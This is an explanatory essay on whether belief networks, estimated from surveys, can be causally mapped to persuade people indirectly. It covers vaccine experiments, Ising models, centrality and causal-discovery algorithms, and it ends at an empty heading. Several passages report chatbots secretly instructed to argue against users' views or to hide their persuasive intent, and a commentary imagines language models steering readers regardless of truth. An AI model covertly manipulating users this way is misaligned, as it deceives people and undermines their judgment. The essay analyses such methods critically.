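# Can belief networks be causally mapped well enough to steer people indirectly?

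## What steering someone through a belief network would require

A belief network is a set of beliefs or attitudes and the links between them. Psychologists and political scientists use such networks to describe, for example, how a parent's view of measles relates to their view of vaccines. If the links represent real influence, a persuader could change one belief by arguing about another. Public health campaigns already try something like this when they promote vaccination by talking about the danger of disease without discussing vaccine safety.

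Horne, Powell and colleagues (2015) tested that approach in *Countering antivaccination attitudes* with 315 adults recruited online. They reasoned that the value a parent sees in vaccinating is its expected utility, which is roughly the chance of preventing an illness times the benefit of staying healthy, minus the chance of a side effect times its harm. Arguments about safety address the side effects, about which sceptical parents already have firm opinions, while arguments about disease address the benefits of preventing illness. One group read a mother's account of her child's measles, looked at photographs of children with measles, mumps and rubella, and read three short warnings about the importance of vaccinating. A second group read evidence that vaccines do not cause autism, and a control group read about an unrelated scientific topic.

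The disease material improved attitudes to vaccination by 0.41 standard deviations (SD, a measure of spread, here of the change scores) compared with the control group. The autism correction did no better than the control text. The indirect route seems to have worked, though the test was not purely indirect, because the material's warnings to vaccinate address vaccination directly. Horne and colleagues also report no separate measure of how dangerous participants thought the diseases were, so it remains an inference that attitudes improved because the diseases seemed more dangerous.

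A belief is something a person takes to be true, such as that measles can kill. An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable view of something, such as vaccination. In an interview with Grossmann (2022), *How we connect our political beliefs*, the political psychologist Mark Brandt describes a network whose nodes are attitudes or identities and whose edges are the connections between them, which can be positive or negative, strong or weak. *Structural balance in complex networks* (2026) also describes models in which the nodes are concepts (a football team, match fixing, oneself) and the edges are beliefs. Brandt's version suits a persuader better because it gives each belief a level that a message could raise or lower.

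The treated belief is the one a message openly addresses, here that disease is dangerous. The goal belief is the one the persuader ultimately wants to change, here that people should vaccinate. Spillover is any change in a belief the message did not address.

### Static and dynamic constraint

The idea of steering someone through a belief network depends on a distinction that the political scientist Philip Converse drew in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (1964). He defined a belief system as ideas and attitudes bound together by "some form of constraint or functional interdependence", and gave constraint two meanings. Static constraint is how well an observer who knows one of a person's attitudes can predict the others. In Converse's example, someone who opposes expanding Social Security probably also opposes steeply progressive income taxes. Dynamic constraint is the probability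 that a change in one idea would require, in the person's own mind, a compensating change in another.

Static constraint helps a persuader guess what a stranger thinks, and so choose an audience, but it doesn't show what else will change if the stranger changes their mind about something. Converse saw two social reasons why attitudes might go together without influencing each other. First, people in the same social position share interests and information, and so arrive at the same combination of views. Converse compared this to the textbook spurious correlation, in which some prior third factor produces both views. Second, ideas spread in "packages", so a person can learn from a party or a church that two positions belong together without knowing why. Converse expected most Americans of the time to know that Communists were atheists, but doubted that more than a quarter would even try to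 explain the connection.

Dynamic constraint is the kind a persuader needs, but even that doesn't determine how the person will respond. Converse imagined a voter who likes both a policy and a party that supports it. If the party turns against the policy, one of the voter's views has to change, and it may be their view of the policy or of the party. Similarly, a parent who becomes frightened of measles might keep the child away from crowds instead of booking a vaccination.

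Coppock and Green argue in *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?* that testing for dynamic constraint requires an initial change in one attitude that is genuine, large enough for its consequences to be detectable, and caused by something that directly affects only that attitude. A terrorist attack or a financial crisis doesn't meet the last requirement because it can affect many opinions directly. The warnings in the vaccine experiment raise the same problem on a small scale.

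### Indirect persuasion need not be covert

Indirect persuasion means changing a goal belief by arguing about a different belief that influences it. Persuasion is covert when the persuader hides the intent to persuade. Indirect persuasion can be open, as when a health agency announces its purpose and then talks only about measles, and covert persuasion can address the goal belief directly.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot for everyday use. For some of their 3,160 participants, they secretly instructed it to argue against the person's position on universal basic income whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. After eight weeks, attitudes had moved by 0.034 SD, compared with 0.36 SD after a single openly persuasive conversation. Four in ten people in the secret condition never encountered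 the argument, and those who did usually got a brief mention. The study tested whether concealed arguments, made when the chance arose, would change attitudes on the same topic, so it provides little evidence about whether a change in one belief would spread to another.

Concealment can matter to an indirect persuader. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy under instructions to hide its persuasive goal. Support rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. Labeling the chatbot as AI made no practical difference, but showing people its intent and instructions cut the increase to 6.3 points, even though every group had heard that the chat came from a campaign promoting the policy. An indirect persuader might keep more hidden, since a listener can notice an argument about measles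 without guessing which further belief it is meant to change. The experiment did not test this.

### Four requirements

For indirect persuasion to work, the treated belief and the goal belief must be linked, and influence must run from the treated belief to the goal belief. The persuader must also be able to change the treated belief, and enough of that change must carry over to the goal belief. Vaccination research shows how each of these four conditions can fail.

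It is hard to tell from even a strong correlation whether one belief influences another. In the experiment by Horne and colleagues, belief that vaccines cause autism correlated at −0.70 with favourable attitudes to vaccines. A general distrust of medicine could produce that correlation even if neither influenced the other. Seeing updates spread among correlated beliefs doesn't settle the question either. García‐Arch, Ballestero‐Arnau and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored and Propagated Updating Within Pseudoscientific Belief Systems*, asked 300 Americans to rate 20 pseudoscientific claims twice. The second time, after each rating, participants saw how strongly a national sample agreed with the claim. The gap between their ratings and the sample's shrank over the course of the task. In the best-fitting model, a surprise on one claim affected ratings of later claims in proportion to how closely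 the claims correlated, while people stayed near their starting views.

Real links between beliefs would produce this result, but participants would respond in much the same way if they drew one general lesson, that other people are more sceptical of this sort of thing, and applied it to every item. Because everybody received feedback on every claim, the experiment cannot show how changing one belief alone would affect its neighbours.

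Two beliefs may also be linked only in people who think about them together. Converse described an experiment in which the psychologist William McGuire scattered the parts of several syllogisms through a long questionnaire, without telling the students that they were connected. A week later, the students' answers were more consistent. Just thinking about the propositions close together seems to have prompted the change. This suggests that changing one belief may not be enough to change the target belief if the listener never connects the two.

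Steering also requires knowing which belief influences the other, and a correlation doesn't show this. If a survey asks people how likely they are to catch flu this year, someone who has already decided to get the vaccine can sensibly answer "not very", in which case the intention has shaped the risk belief. Parsons, Newby and French (2018), in *Do interventions containing risk messages increase risk appraisal*, warn about this ambiguity; 14 of the 18 trials in their review asked the question that way. Asking how likely flu would be without the vaccine removes some of the confusion. But a person who favours vaccination for other reasons, perhaps because a trusted doctor recommended it, may come to see the disease as more serious because they favour the vaccine. Frightening that person further would do little to change the goal belief, even though the two beliefs correlate.

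The intervention must also change the belief it targets. Across the trials that Parsons and colleagues pooled, risk messages raised beliefs about risk by only 0.16 SD. They had a somewhat larger effect on how susceptible to a disease people felt (0.20 SD) and no detectable effect on how severe people thought it was. The autism correction in the 2015 experiment also reduced the mistaken belief only slightly, so attitudes to vaccines may have stayed the same because the belief has little effect on them or because the belief changed too little.

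The evidence is most uneven on how far a change in the treated belief carries through to intentions and behaviour. Parsons and colleagues found an average effect of 0.14 SD on intention to vaccinate and 0.04 on actual vaccination, and could not distinguish either from zero. Sheeran, Harris and Epton (2014), in *Does heightening risk appraisals change people's intentions and behavior?*, had found larger effects for vaccination, 0.38 on intention and 0.33 on behaviour. They included only experiments that succeeded in raising people's sense of risk, because they wanted to know what follows from such a change. A campaign planner cannot know in advance which messages will do this. Together, the two reviews suggest that much of the difficulty lies in changing the treated belief, though most of the trials in the later review had a high risk of bias, and a message about risk may also affect intentions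 by some other path.

Spillover can also strengthen false beliefs. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes an earlier trial by Brendan Nyhan and colleagues in which images of sick children increased belief in the false link between vaccines and autism. Horne and colleagues adapted their disease material from that trial, and it improved attitudes to vaccines. A map that included only disease danger and willingness to vaccinate would not have predicted the autism effect.

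### How a change shrinks along a chain

Suppose a conversation moves the treated belief by 0.40 SD, and suppose the causal link to the goal belief has a strength of 0.2, meaning that a change of one SD in the treated belief causes a change of 0.2 SD in the goal belief. The goal belief then moves by

0.40 × 0.2 = 0.08 SD.

If the goal lies one belief further on, behind a second link of the same strength, it moves by

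0.40 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.016 SD.

This arithmetic assumes a simple linear model, in which the effect along a path is the first change multiplied by the strength of every link on the way. The spillover ratio is the share of the first change that reaches the goal belief, 0.2 in the one-step case and 0.04 in the two-step case. The effects of separate paths add up, so a treated belief with several paths to the goal belief moves it more than a single path would, though paths with opposing effects subtract from the total.

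With a link of 0.2, the treated belief has to be more than five times as easy to move as the goal belief before arguing about it works better than arguing about the goal directly. Matching the 0.36 SD change from the open conversation about basic income would take a change of 1.8 SD in the treated belief, which would be hard to achieve in one conversation. The indirect approach may still work better where people refuse to discuss the goal at all, or where their views on it are close to immovable.

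Small effects also require large samples to measure. By the usual formula for a two-group trial (80% power, a 5% significance level), detecting a change of 0.40 SD takes about 100 people per group, 0.08 SD about 2,450, and 0.016 SD about 61,000. So the links to unexpected beliefs, which a persuader would most like to know about, are also the hardest to confirm by experiment.

### A search that is indifferent to truth

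If all the requirements held, one could calculate which belief to argue about. Powell, Weisman and Markman (2018), in *Articulating lay theories through graphical models*, fitted a network to survey answers about vaccination, and an online commentary on their work used a toy version to raise a worry. Suppose willingness to vaccinate equals 0.7 times belief in vaccine safety plus 0.3 times belief in the danger of measles, and a health authority can afford one campaign. A campaign about safety would raise belief in safety by 0.1 and so willingness by 0.07. A campaign about measles would raise belief in its danger by 0.3 and so willingness by 0.09. The authority should choose the measles campaign, even though belief in safety has the larger weight.

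The calculation doesn't depend on what the beliefs are about. The same numbers could describe willingness to buy a soft drink instead of willingness to vaccinate, with the belief that the drink is not unhealthy in place of safety and the belief that it tastes good in place of danger. Advertising the taste would then work better. If the weights were 0.8 and 0.2, telling people that the drink is not unhealthy would work better (0.08 against 0.06). An algorithm that looks for the belief change most likely to flip a decision doesn't take into account whether the new belief is true. The commentary imagined language models running such a search on the people who read their output. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) has since simulated at least the listener, as a network of beliefs whose probabilities change as arguments arrive.

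The search could still favour accurate claims if they are easier to support with evidence and therefore change beliefs more. How often this happens is an empirical question, and the formula would score an equally effective falsehood just as highly.

Steering someone through a belief network would also require knowing which beliefs influence which, and how strongly. To infer the direction of influence from survey answers, Powell and colleagues assumed that general outlooks, such as scepticism about medical authority, can cause specific beliefs about vaccines but not the reverse. A reader of the commentary objected that specific beliefs sometimes come first. A parent might decide that one vaccine harmed a child and only then lose faith in doctors. An algorithm that had this direction backwards would target the wrong belief.

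The same method has an honest use, as noted in the commentary. A propagandist looks for the belief whose change would reverse someone's decision in order to lead them to a conclusion chosen in advance, but two people can run the same search to find the crux of a disagreement. If they learn that their disagreement over a vaccine depends on how dangerous measles is, they can look that up and decide based on what they find.

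## Belief networks estimated from survey correlations

The weights in the vaccination and soft-drink calculations were made up. To estimate real weights, researchers usually start with a survey that asks many people the same questions once. Each question becomes a node, and the weight of the link between two questions comes from how their answers vary together across people.

### From answers to links

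Plain correlations make a poor map because most beliefs about a topic correlate with most others. Suppose a survey covers three beliefs: that vaccine makers are honest (A), that vaccines are safe (B), and that children should be vaccinated (C). A and B correlate at 0.5, B and C at 0.5, and A and C at 0.25. A and C may be directly linked, or they may correlate only because each correlates with B.

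Partial correlations separate these cases. A partial correlation is the association that remains between two variables when the other measured variables stay constant. To compute it, researchers put the covariances between all the questions in a matrix Σ, invert the matrix to get K = Σ⁻¹, and take

partial correlation of i and j = −Kᵢⱼ / √(Kᵢᵢ × Kⱼⱼ).

If every answer has a standard deviation of 1, the inverse matrix for the example is

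| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.33 | −0.67 | 0 |
| B | −0.67 | 1.67 | −0.67 |
| C | 0 | −0.67 | 1.33 |

The partial correlation of A and B is 0.67 / √(1.33 × 1.67), or about 0.45. It is the same for B and C, and zero for A and C. The network is therefore A–B–C, with no line between A and C because their links to B already account for their correlation (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25). The lines have no arrowheads because the correlations would be the same whether A influences B and B influences C, C influences B and B influences A, or B influences both A and C.

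The gap between A and C also depends on what the survey asked. Without the question about safety, A and C would have a link of 0.25. Chambon, Dalege and colleagues (2026), in *Network psychometrics in practice*, repeat the advice to include at most 30 nodes, and preferably fewer, because each added node brings many more possible links to estimate. The number of possible links rises from 435 for 30 beliefs to 19,900 for 200. A limit of 30 is tight for a persuader looking for unexpected routes.

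In a real sample, hardly any partial correlation comes out at exactly zero, so researchers add a penalty that removes the weak ones. A common method, the LASSO, predicts each answer from all the others and chooses the coefficients b that minimise

prediction error + λ × (sum of the absolute values of b).

The second term penalizes every coefficient, so coefficients that improve the prediction only a little shrink to exactly zero, and their links disappear. A larger λ removes more links. Researchers typically set λ using the extended Bayesian information criterion, a score that improves with fit and worsens with each link kept. A missing link therefore means that the data did not justify including one, which is weak evidence of no connection if the survey was small.

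In *Consolidation and change*, Bertero and Franetovic (2025) applied this method to 1,188 Americans' answers to 22 questions about inequality. The method kept about 31% of the 231 possible links. Some of the strongest links joined nearly identical questions, such as whether political connections help people get ahead and whether knowing the right people does. A persuader gains little from a link like that, because an argument about one belief is almost an argument about the other. Another of the strongest links, between seeing income differences as too large and wanting the government to reduce them, would be more useful if it were causal.

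A single network estimated from the whole sample in the same data would be wrong for the people least and most angry about inequality. Bertero and Franetovic let each link vary with this anger, assuming a straight-line relationship. The link between wanting government redistribution and judging that the government fails at it rose from 0.025 at no anger to 0.665 at maximum anger.

### The Ising model for yes/no answers

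When answers are yes or no, researchers often use the Ising model, which physicists devised to describe magnets. Each belief xᵢ has the value +1 if the person endorses it and −1 if not. Every possible pattern of answers x has an energy,

H(x) = −Σ τᵢxᵢ − Σ ωᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ,

in which the second sum counts each pair once. The threshold τᵢ is the person's inclination to endorse belief i regardless of the other beliefs. The weight ωᵢⱼ is positive if two beliefs support each other and negative if they conflict. Patterns with lower energy are more likely:

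P(x) = exp(−H(x)/T) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. T is the temperature. At a high temperature the answers are close to random, and at a low one they settle into the most consistent pattern. Doubling T has the same effect as halving every threshold and weight, so researchers who fit the model to a single survey usually set T to 1. They estimate the weights with logistic regressions and the same kind of penalty.

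*Toward a Formalized Account of Attitudes* (Dalege, Borsboom and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the model with a voter named Bob, who thinks that Barack Obama is competent, intelligent and a good leader. Each belief has a threshold of 0.3, and each pair of beliefs is connected by a weight of 0.5. A strong argument against Obama's competence lowers the threshold of that belief to −0.3. The most likely outcome is still that Bob endorses all three beliefs (44%), but he is more likely to reject all three (24%) than to reject only the belief that Obama is competent (11%).

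Dalege and colleagues also tried weights of 0.1 and 1. Applying the formula before and after the argument gives the following chances that Bob endorses each belief:

| Weight of each link | Competent, before and after | Intelligent, before and after | Spillover ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 67.4% → 38.4% | 67.4% → 64.6% | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 78.7% → 52.7% | 78.7% → 64.6% | 0.54 |
| 1 | 84.6% → 62.4% | 84.6% → 64.6% | 0.90 |

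Stronger links pass more of the change on to other beliefs, but they also reduce the change in the targeted belief, which falls by 29 points with weak links and 22 with strong ones. So the people whose beliefs are most strongly linked, who look most promising for indirect persuasion, should also be harder to move on the targeted belief.

### The Causal Attitude Network model

The estimation does not require the weights to represent influence. That interpretation comes from the Causal Attitude Network model, a theory Dalege and colleagues introduced in the same paper. In this model, an attitude is a network of "evaluative reactions" to something (beliefs, feelings and behaviours), and the links are causal influences between them.

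Dalege and colleagues were arguing against an older statistical model in which a hidden attitude causes all the answers, much as a room's temperature causes the readings of several thermometers. In that model, the answers don't affect each other, and a second perfect measure of the attitude adds no information to the first. They think both features are implausible for attitudes. Believing that snakes are dangerous makes people afraid of them, and people often have mixed views of the same thing, which would be measurement error if a single attitude produced every answer.

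Dalege and colleagues propose instead that reactions correlate because people try to keep them consistent. While an attitude is forming, the influence may go one way, as when Bob decides that Obama is honest and infers that he cares about people like Bob. Once Bob holds both judgments, each supports the other, so an incident that makes Obama seem more caring also makes him seem more honest. People want to be accurate as well as consistent, so the researchers expect tight clusters of similar reactions with only a few links between clusters. Someone can then think a politician is warm but incompetent without much strain.

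These are reasonable psychological arguments, but survey correlations can't show which of the two models is correct. Suppose three opinions correlate with one another at 0.5 only because party loyalty influences all three. If the survey doesn't measure loyalty, every partial correlation is 0.33, and the estimated network links all three opinions to one another even though none influences another. Dalege and colleagues make the converse point about intelligence tests, that simulated networks of interacting abilities can produce the correlations psychologists usually attribute to underlying factors.

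The theory predicts that if one reaction changes and stays changed, others will follow, starting with those in the same cluster. Well-connected reactions should be hard to change, but changing them should have larger consequences. Strong attitudes, which resist change and guide behaviour, should correspond to densely connected networks.

Dalege and colleagues first tested whether the networks had the "small-world" structure they expected, using 2,257 Americans' views of the 1984 presidential candidates. A small-world network has more clustering than a random network, but the paths between its nodes are about as short. An index above 1 indicates this structure. The index was 1.16 for Ronald Reagan and 1.25 for Walter Mondale, just above the upper limits for random networks of 1.13 and 1.19. The result fits the theory, but a questionnaire with several similar questions about warmth and several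 about competence would tend to produce clusters anyway.

Dalege, Borsboom and colleagues (2017) ran a larger test of the prediction about strong attitudes in *A Network Perspective on Attitude Strength*, using election surveys from 1980 to 2012 with 18,795 respondents. They grouped respondents by interest in the campaign and estimated 54 networks, one for each group's view of each major candidate. Groups with more interest in the campaign had more connected networks. Groups with more connected networks also had more stable attitudes, and their attitudes predicted their votes better.

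The theory predicts this pattern, but other explanations could also account for it. People who follow a campaign have probably made up their minds about the candidates and answer less haphazardly, and haphazard answers weaken every correlation. A single underlying attitude, held more firmly by interested voters, would also make their answers more consistent, more stable and more predictive of their votes. None of these surveys tested whether changing one reaction would change the others.

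*Networks of beliefs* (Dalege, Galesic and Olsson, 2024), one of two later theories that extend the model, adds what a person thinks other people believe. It distinguishes personal dissonance (conflict among one's own beliefs), social dissonance (conflict between one's own beliefs and those one attributes to friends) and external dissonance (a mismatch between what one thinks friends believe and what they actually believe). Conflict creates pressure to change only when the person feels it, which requires attention. The equations represent more attention as a lower temperature, which makes beliefs more consistent. Two surveys, of 973 and 669 people, supported the theory's assumptions and predictions.

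For a persuader, this means a map of someone's own beliefs is incomplete. A parent may come to think that vaccines are safe and still hold back from vaccinating her child because her friends seem to disagree. The same idea may explain why McGuire's students became more consistent after merely thinking about related propositions together.

*The Learning Ising Attitude Model (LIAM)* lets the links between nodes change through Hebbian learning, a rule from neural network research that adjusts connections according to how nodes are active together. In the simulations, combining this rule with high attention leads to networks whose links are consistent with each other. If people work this way, a long persuasive conversation could change the links that the persuader mapped at the start.

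### Centrality as a guide to where to intervene

Centrality measures how strongly a node is connected to the rest of its network. The most common version, strength, adds up the absolute weights of a node's links. In the A–B–C example, B has a strength of 0.89 and A and C have 0.45 each. Closeness measures how short the paths are from a node to all the others, and betweenness counts how often a node lies on the shortest path between two others.

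Central beliefs appeal to a persuader because, if links carry influence, a change in one should reach more of the network. In the 1984 data, Dalege and colleagues found that the most strongly connected judgment of Reagan was whether he "really cares about people like you". They expected this judgment to be very hard to change but to have a large effect on the rest of the attitude if it did change. Researchers also treat centrality as a sign of importance more generally. In *The structure of mass political belief systems*, Bentall, Zavlis and colleagues (2025) studied 2,058 British adults and estimated separate networks by political leaning. Attitudes to gay rights were the most central node on the right and in the centre, and the researchers concluded that these attitudes play an important and largely unrecognised role in ideological positioning.

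A network without arrows isn't enough to support that conclusion. In the three-belief example, the survey correlations would be the same whether A influences B and B influences C, or B influences both A and C. In the first case, raising A by 1 SD raises B by 0.5 SD and C by 0.25 SD, while raising B by 1 SD raises only C, by 0.5 SD. A is therefore the better target, even though B is twice as central. In the second case, B is the better target, and changing A doesn't affect B or C.

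Chambon and colleagues warn that centrality does not support causal inference. When people are surveyed only once, a high centrality score may mean that a belief influences many others, that many others influence it, or both. They also say that scores depend on which questions the survey included and don't carry over to other networks. They consider two centrality measures, closeness and betweenness, unsuitable for psychological networks. Jonas Dalege, who used both measures in 2016, co-wrote this later advice.

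A central belief may be a poor target even where it influences many others, because it may be hard to change. In *What Is Central to Political Belief System Networks?*, Brandt, Sibley and Osborne (2019) found that attachments to parties and ideological labels were 0.78 to 0.97 SD more central than positions on issues across seven waves of a representative survey in New Zealand. Someone's party is usually harder to change than their view of a tax. These attachments are also the most obvious candidates for a common cause of positions on issues, so leaving them out of a survey could create misleading links between those positions.

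### Simulated interventions

Because real interventions are expensive, researchers often simulate them on a fitted or invented network. Brandt and Sleegers (2021), in *Evaluating Belief System Networks as a Theory of Political Belief System Dynamics*, built an Ising model of one person's political attitudes and identities, in which outside events influence some of the nodes. The model reproduced at least six findings that political scientists had explained separately, including the consistency of attitudes, the effect of party cues, and spillover from one attitude to another. One simple mechanism can therefore account for all of them. But Brandt and Sleegers built causal links into the model, so while it shows that such links would be enough to produce spillover, it doesn't show whether people have them.

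Bertero and Franetovic used an Ising network estimated from their inequality survey. They turned each answer into a yes or no and simulated groups of 3,000 people. In the baseline group, every belief had a threshold of −0.1. In each of 22 other groups, they raised the threshold of one belief to +1 and left the rest alone. They added up each simulated person's 22 answers, which gives a total between −22 and +22.

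The baseline total was −5.46. Since a belief that flips from no to yes adds 2 points by itself, the researchers counted any rise clearly above 2 as evidence that the change had spread. Eight beliefs passed this test. Three of them were also the most central beliefs: that income differences are too large, that race matters for getting ahead, and that the government should redistribute income. The match with centrality wasn't perfect, because the beliefs that being born a man or a woman matters for getting ahead and that the government fails to reduce income differences also passed, though they were only moderately central.

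Bertero and Franetovic write that the simulation "provides evidence for" Converse's ideas about how belief systems change. It is hard to see how it could. In an Ising model with T = 1, a small rise in the threshold of belief i changes the average answer on belief j by

change in xⱼ ≈ (rise in τᵢ) × (covariance of xᵢ and xⱼ).

In the simulated population, a small push on one belief shifts the others in proportion to how strongly they already covary with it. Those covariances come from weights fitted to the survey's correlations. Pushing a belief that correlates with many others therefore has the widest effect, whatever caused the correlations. The effects of larger pushes, like the ones in this study, aren't exactly proportional to the covariances, but they still depend on the same weights.

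In the triangle of opinions produced by party loyalty, someone who reads the links of 0.33 as mutual influence would predict that raising one opinion by 1 SD raises the other two by 0.5 SD, which is exactly their correlation with the first. The true effect is zero, because only loyalty influences any of the opinions. No amount of extra survey data of the same kind would reveal the mistake.

Bertero and Franetovic acknowledge some of this. They say that observing change directly requires repeated surveys, that the magnet model has limited use for planning real interventions, and that central beliefs may be the hardest to move. They cite two experiments on real people, which conflict on whether changing perceptions also changes views on redistribution. Argentines who had overestimated their place in the income distribution supported redistribution more after learning their true position. In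 Mexico, information about inequality and social mobility changed what people perceived but not their views on how income should be distributed or taxed.

The same caution applies to simulations of whole societies. In *SimPol* (2026), belief networks from European surveys shape how simulated citizens respond to one another. The simulated populations did not polarise when citizens paid little attention to the coherence of their own beliefs, but polarised moderately when citizens paid a lot of attention to both coherence and agreeing with others. The simulation treats the survey links as influences, and whether real populations would behave the same way depends on whether those links really are influences. Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt tested network predictions more directly, through experiments, in *Belief system networks can be used to predict where to expect dynamic constraint*.

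### Do estimated networks replicate?

A map is of little use, even as a description, if a new survey would produce a different one. Psychiatric researchers have argued for years about whether symptom networks replicate. Forbes and colleagues compared such networks and reported considerable problems with replication. Fried, van Borkulo and Epskamp replied in *On the Importance of Estimating Parameter Uncertainty in Network Psychometrics* that these comparisons need estimates of how uncertain each link is. Two samples can produce different networks simply because a weak link was just strong enough to remain after the penalty in one sample but not in the other.

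The best evidence on whether political belief networks replicate comes from *Estimating and examining the replicability of belief system networks* (Brandt, 2020), which used World Values Survey answers from 52,826 people in 31 countries. Individual links, overall connectivity and the proportion of positive links replicated relatively well. So did expected influence, a centrality measure that adds up a node's positive links and subtracts its negative ones. Three other centrality measures, strength, closeness and betweenness, were less stable. Networks from smaller samples or politically unstable countries also tended to replicate less well.

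In the inequality study, by contrast, the ranking by strength stayed reliable even when Bertero and Franetovic dropped 75% of the sample, so it did not depend on a few respondents. But Brandt's results are a reason not to expect the same stability in every survey. Someone choosing a target by strength alone could pick a different belief if they repeated the survey, particularly in a country where party alignments are changing.

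Successful replication would not show that the links are causal, because a common cause such as party loyalty would probably produce the same misleading links in the next sample.

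## When survey data can show which belief influences which

Partial correlations don't show which way influence runs between two beliefs. Structure learning, which psychologists also call causal discovery, uses algorithms to infer a network's links from data. The algorithms can also infer the direction of some links from a single survey, but only under assumptions that often don't hold for beliefs.

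### Observing a belief and setting it

A directed graph represents each influence as an arrow from cause to effect. Most algorithms search for a directed acyclic graph, in which no path of arrows leads back to its starting point. A Bayesian network combines such a graph with the probability of each variable given its direct causes. For A→B→C, the probability of any combination of answers is

P(A, B, C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | B).

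Observing a value means finding people who already have it, while setting a value means changing it from outside. Suppose trust in vaccine makers (A) leads people to think that vaccines are safe (B). Then someone who thinks vaccines are safe probably trusts the makers too. But if a persuader uses some other argument to convince a sceptic that vaccines are safe, the sceptic's view of the makers stays the same. In the formula, setting B removes the term P(B | A) and leaves P(A) unchanged. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed much of this theory, writes do(B = b) for setting B to the value b.

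Let C again be the belief that children should be vaccinated, with correlations of 0.5 between A and B, 0.5 between B and C, and 0.25 between A and C. A person who is 1 SD above average on A will be about 0.25 SD above average on C, whichever way the arrows point. The effect of raising a belief by 1 SD does depend on the arrows:

| Graph | Raise A | Raise B | Raise C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A→B→C | B +0.50, C +0.25 | C +0.50 | no effect |
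| C→B→A | no effect | A +0.50 | B +0.50, A +0.25 |
| A←B→C | no effect | A +0.50, C +0.50 | no effect |

Arguing that vaccine makers are honest would change views on vaccinating children only in the first graph. A survey can't show which graph is right, however many people answer it, because Bayes' rule turns each graph's formula into the others:

P(A) P(B | A) P(C | B) = P(C) P(B | C) P(A | B) = P(B) P(A | B) P(C | B).

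These graphs are Markov equivalent, meaning they imply the same conditional independences. Here the only one is that A and C are independent given B.

### Colliders

The graph A→B←C is different. B is a collider, a variable with two arrows pointing into it. Suppose that trust in doctors and fear of measles both make parents more willing to vaccinate, each correlating at 0.5 with willingness, and that trust and fear are unrelated to each other. Among parents who are equally willing, those with little fear of measles will tend to trust doctors more, because something else must account for their willingness. The partial correlation of trust and fear is

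(0 − 0.5 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.5²) = −0.33.

The two causes of a collider are uncorrelated until the analysis holds the collider constant, whereas the two ends of a chain or a fork are correlated until it holds the middle variable constant. This difference lets an algorithm infer the direction of influence from survey data.

It also makes undirected networks misleading, because they hold every other variable constant. In this example, the network would contain a negative link between trust and fear although neither affects the other. Ryan, Bringmann and Schuurman (2022), in *The Challenge of Generating Causal Hypotheses Using Network Models*, attribute much of these networks' popularity to the perception that they help find causes. They argue that researchers poorly understand what the networks can reveal about causes, because nobody presents them as tools for causal discovery.

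The extra links also distort centrality. Dablander and Hinne (2019), in *Node centrality measures are a poor substitute for causal inference*, generated random directed graphs of 10 to 50 variables, simulated 5,000 observations from each, and estimated an undirected network from the simulated data. They then compared each variable's centrality in the estimated network with its known causal influence in the original graph. In small networks, the rank correlation between the two averaged 0.3 to 0.5. In networks of 30 or more variables, it fell as the links became denser and eventually became negative. In most of the networks, the most central variable was no more likely than a randomly chosen one to be the most influential.

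Dablander and Hinne suggest that this happens because the undirected network links a variable's causes to one another, so variables with many causes but little influence end up in the densest part of the network. Eigenvector centrality, which gives more weight to links with well-connected variables, did much better, but its advantage was less clear when the simulated influences averaged zero instead of 0.3. The simulations also exclude feedback, so they don't show how centrality performs if beliefs influence each other. Even so, *Simulated Intervention on Cross-Sectional Nested Data* (2025) describes the most central nodes as the ones researchers consider the best targets for intervention.

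### How the algorithms search

The PC algorithm, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, relies on tests of conditional independence. Zhu, Tay and Zhang (2026), in *Causal discovery methods in psychological research*, describe four steps:

1. Link every pair of variables.
2. Remove the link between two variables if they are independent, either outright or given some set of other variables. Record the set that made them independent.
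3. Look for pairs that have no link to each other but are both linked to a third variable. If the third variable is not in the recorded set, it must be a collider, so point both arrows into it.
4. Orient any remaining link whose direction would otherwise create a new collider or a loop.

In the vaccine example, A is the belief about vaccine makers, B the belief about safety, and C the belief about vaccinating children. The algorithm removes the link between A and C because they are independent given B. B is in the set recorded when that link was removed, so it isn't a collider (a common effect of A and C). The output is A–B–C without arrowheads, which adds nothing to what the partial correlations already showed.

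The algorithm does better with the data on trust and fear. The two are independent without controlling for anything else, so the recorded set is empty, and the algorithm draws arrows from both into willingness to vaccinate. Suppose the survey also asks whether people would recommend the vaccine to a friend (D), and D is linked only to willingness. An arrow from D to willingness would make willingness a collider between D and trust, so D and trust would be independent. They correlate in the data, so the arrow must run from willingness to D.

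A persuader could use that last arrow, but finding it required two causes of willingness that don't correlate. It would also work with causes that become independent once the analysis holds other measured beliefs constant. Most beliefs about a topic correlate, so surveys may contain few suitable pairs. The method is also fragile, since one mistaken independence test can change the whole graph.

Score-based algorithms compare whole graphs instead, often using the Bayesian information criterion, which again weighs fit against complexity. Scoring every graph is rarely possible. Fung, Sgaier and Huang (2023), in *Discovery of interconnected causal drivers of COVID-19 vaccination intentions in the US*, note that five variables allow 29,281 directed acyclic graphs, and ten allow more than four quintillion. Greedy Equivalence Search therefore starts with no links, adds whichever link improves the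 score most until none does, and then removes links in the same way. Some versions also try reversing arrows. Scoring can't distinguish the three equivalent graphs in the vaccine example, because they fit equally well and have the same number of parameters.

More data can make a score-based search less precise. Zhu and colleagues describe simulations in which the proportion of correct links peaked at around 400 observations and then fell. The penalty for complexity matters less as the sample grows, so the algorithm starts to add false links.

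A third approach, the linear non-Gaussian acyclic model (LiNGAM), can sometimes distinguish graphs that are Markov equivalent. Suppose Y = bX + e, where e stands for everything else that affects Y. If X causes Y, e is independent of X. Regressing X on Y then leaves residuals that depend on Y, unless both X and e are normally distributed. In one analysis that Zhu and colleagues cite, only 5.5% of 693 distributions from psychological studies were strictly normal, which favors the method. But LiNGAM also requires continuous variables with linear relationships, and most surveys use five- or seven-point scales. If many people choose the top point, the skew may reflect the scale more than the way one belief produces another. The standard version also assumes that X and Y have no hidden common cause.

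### Hidden common causes

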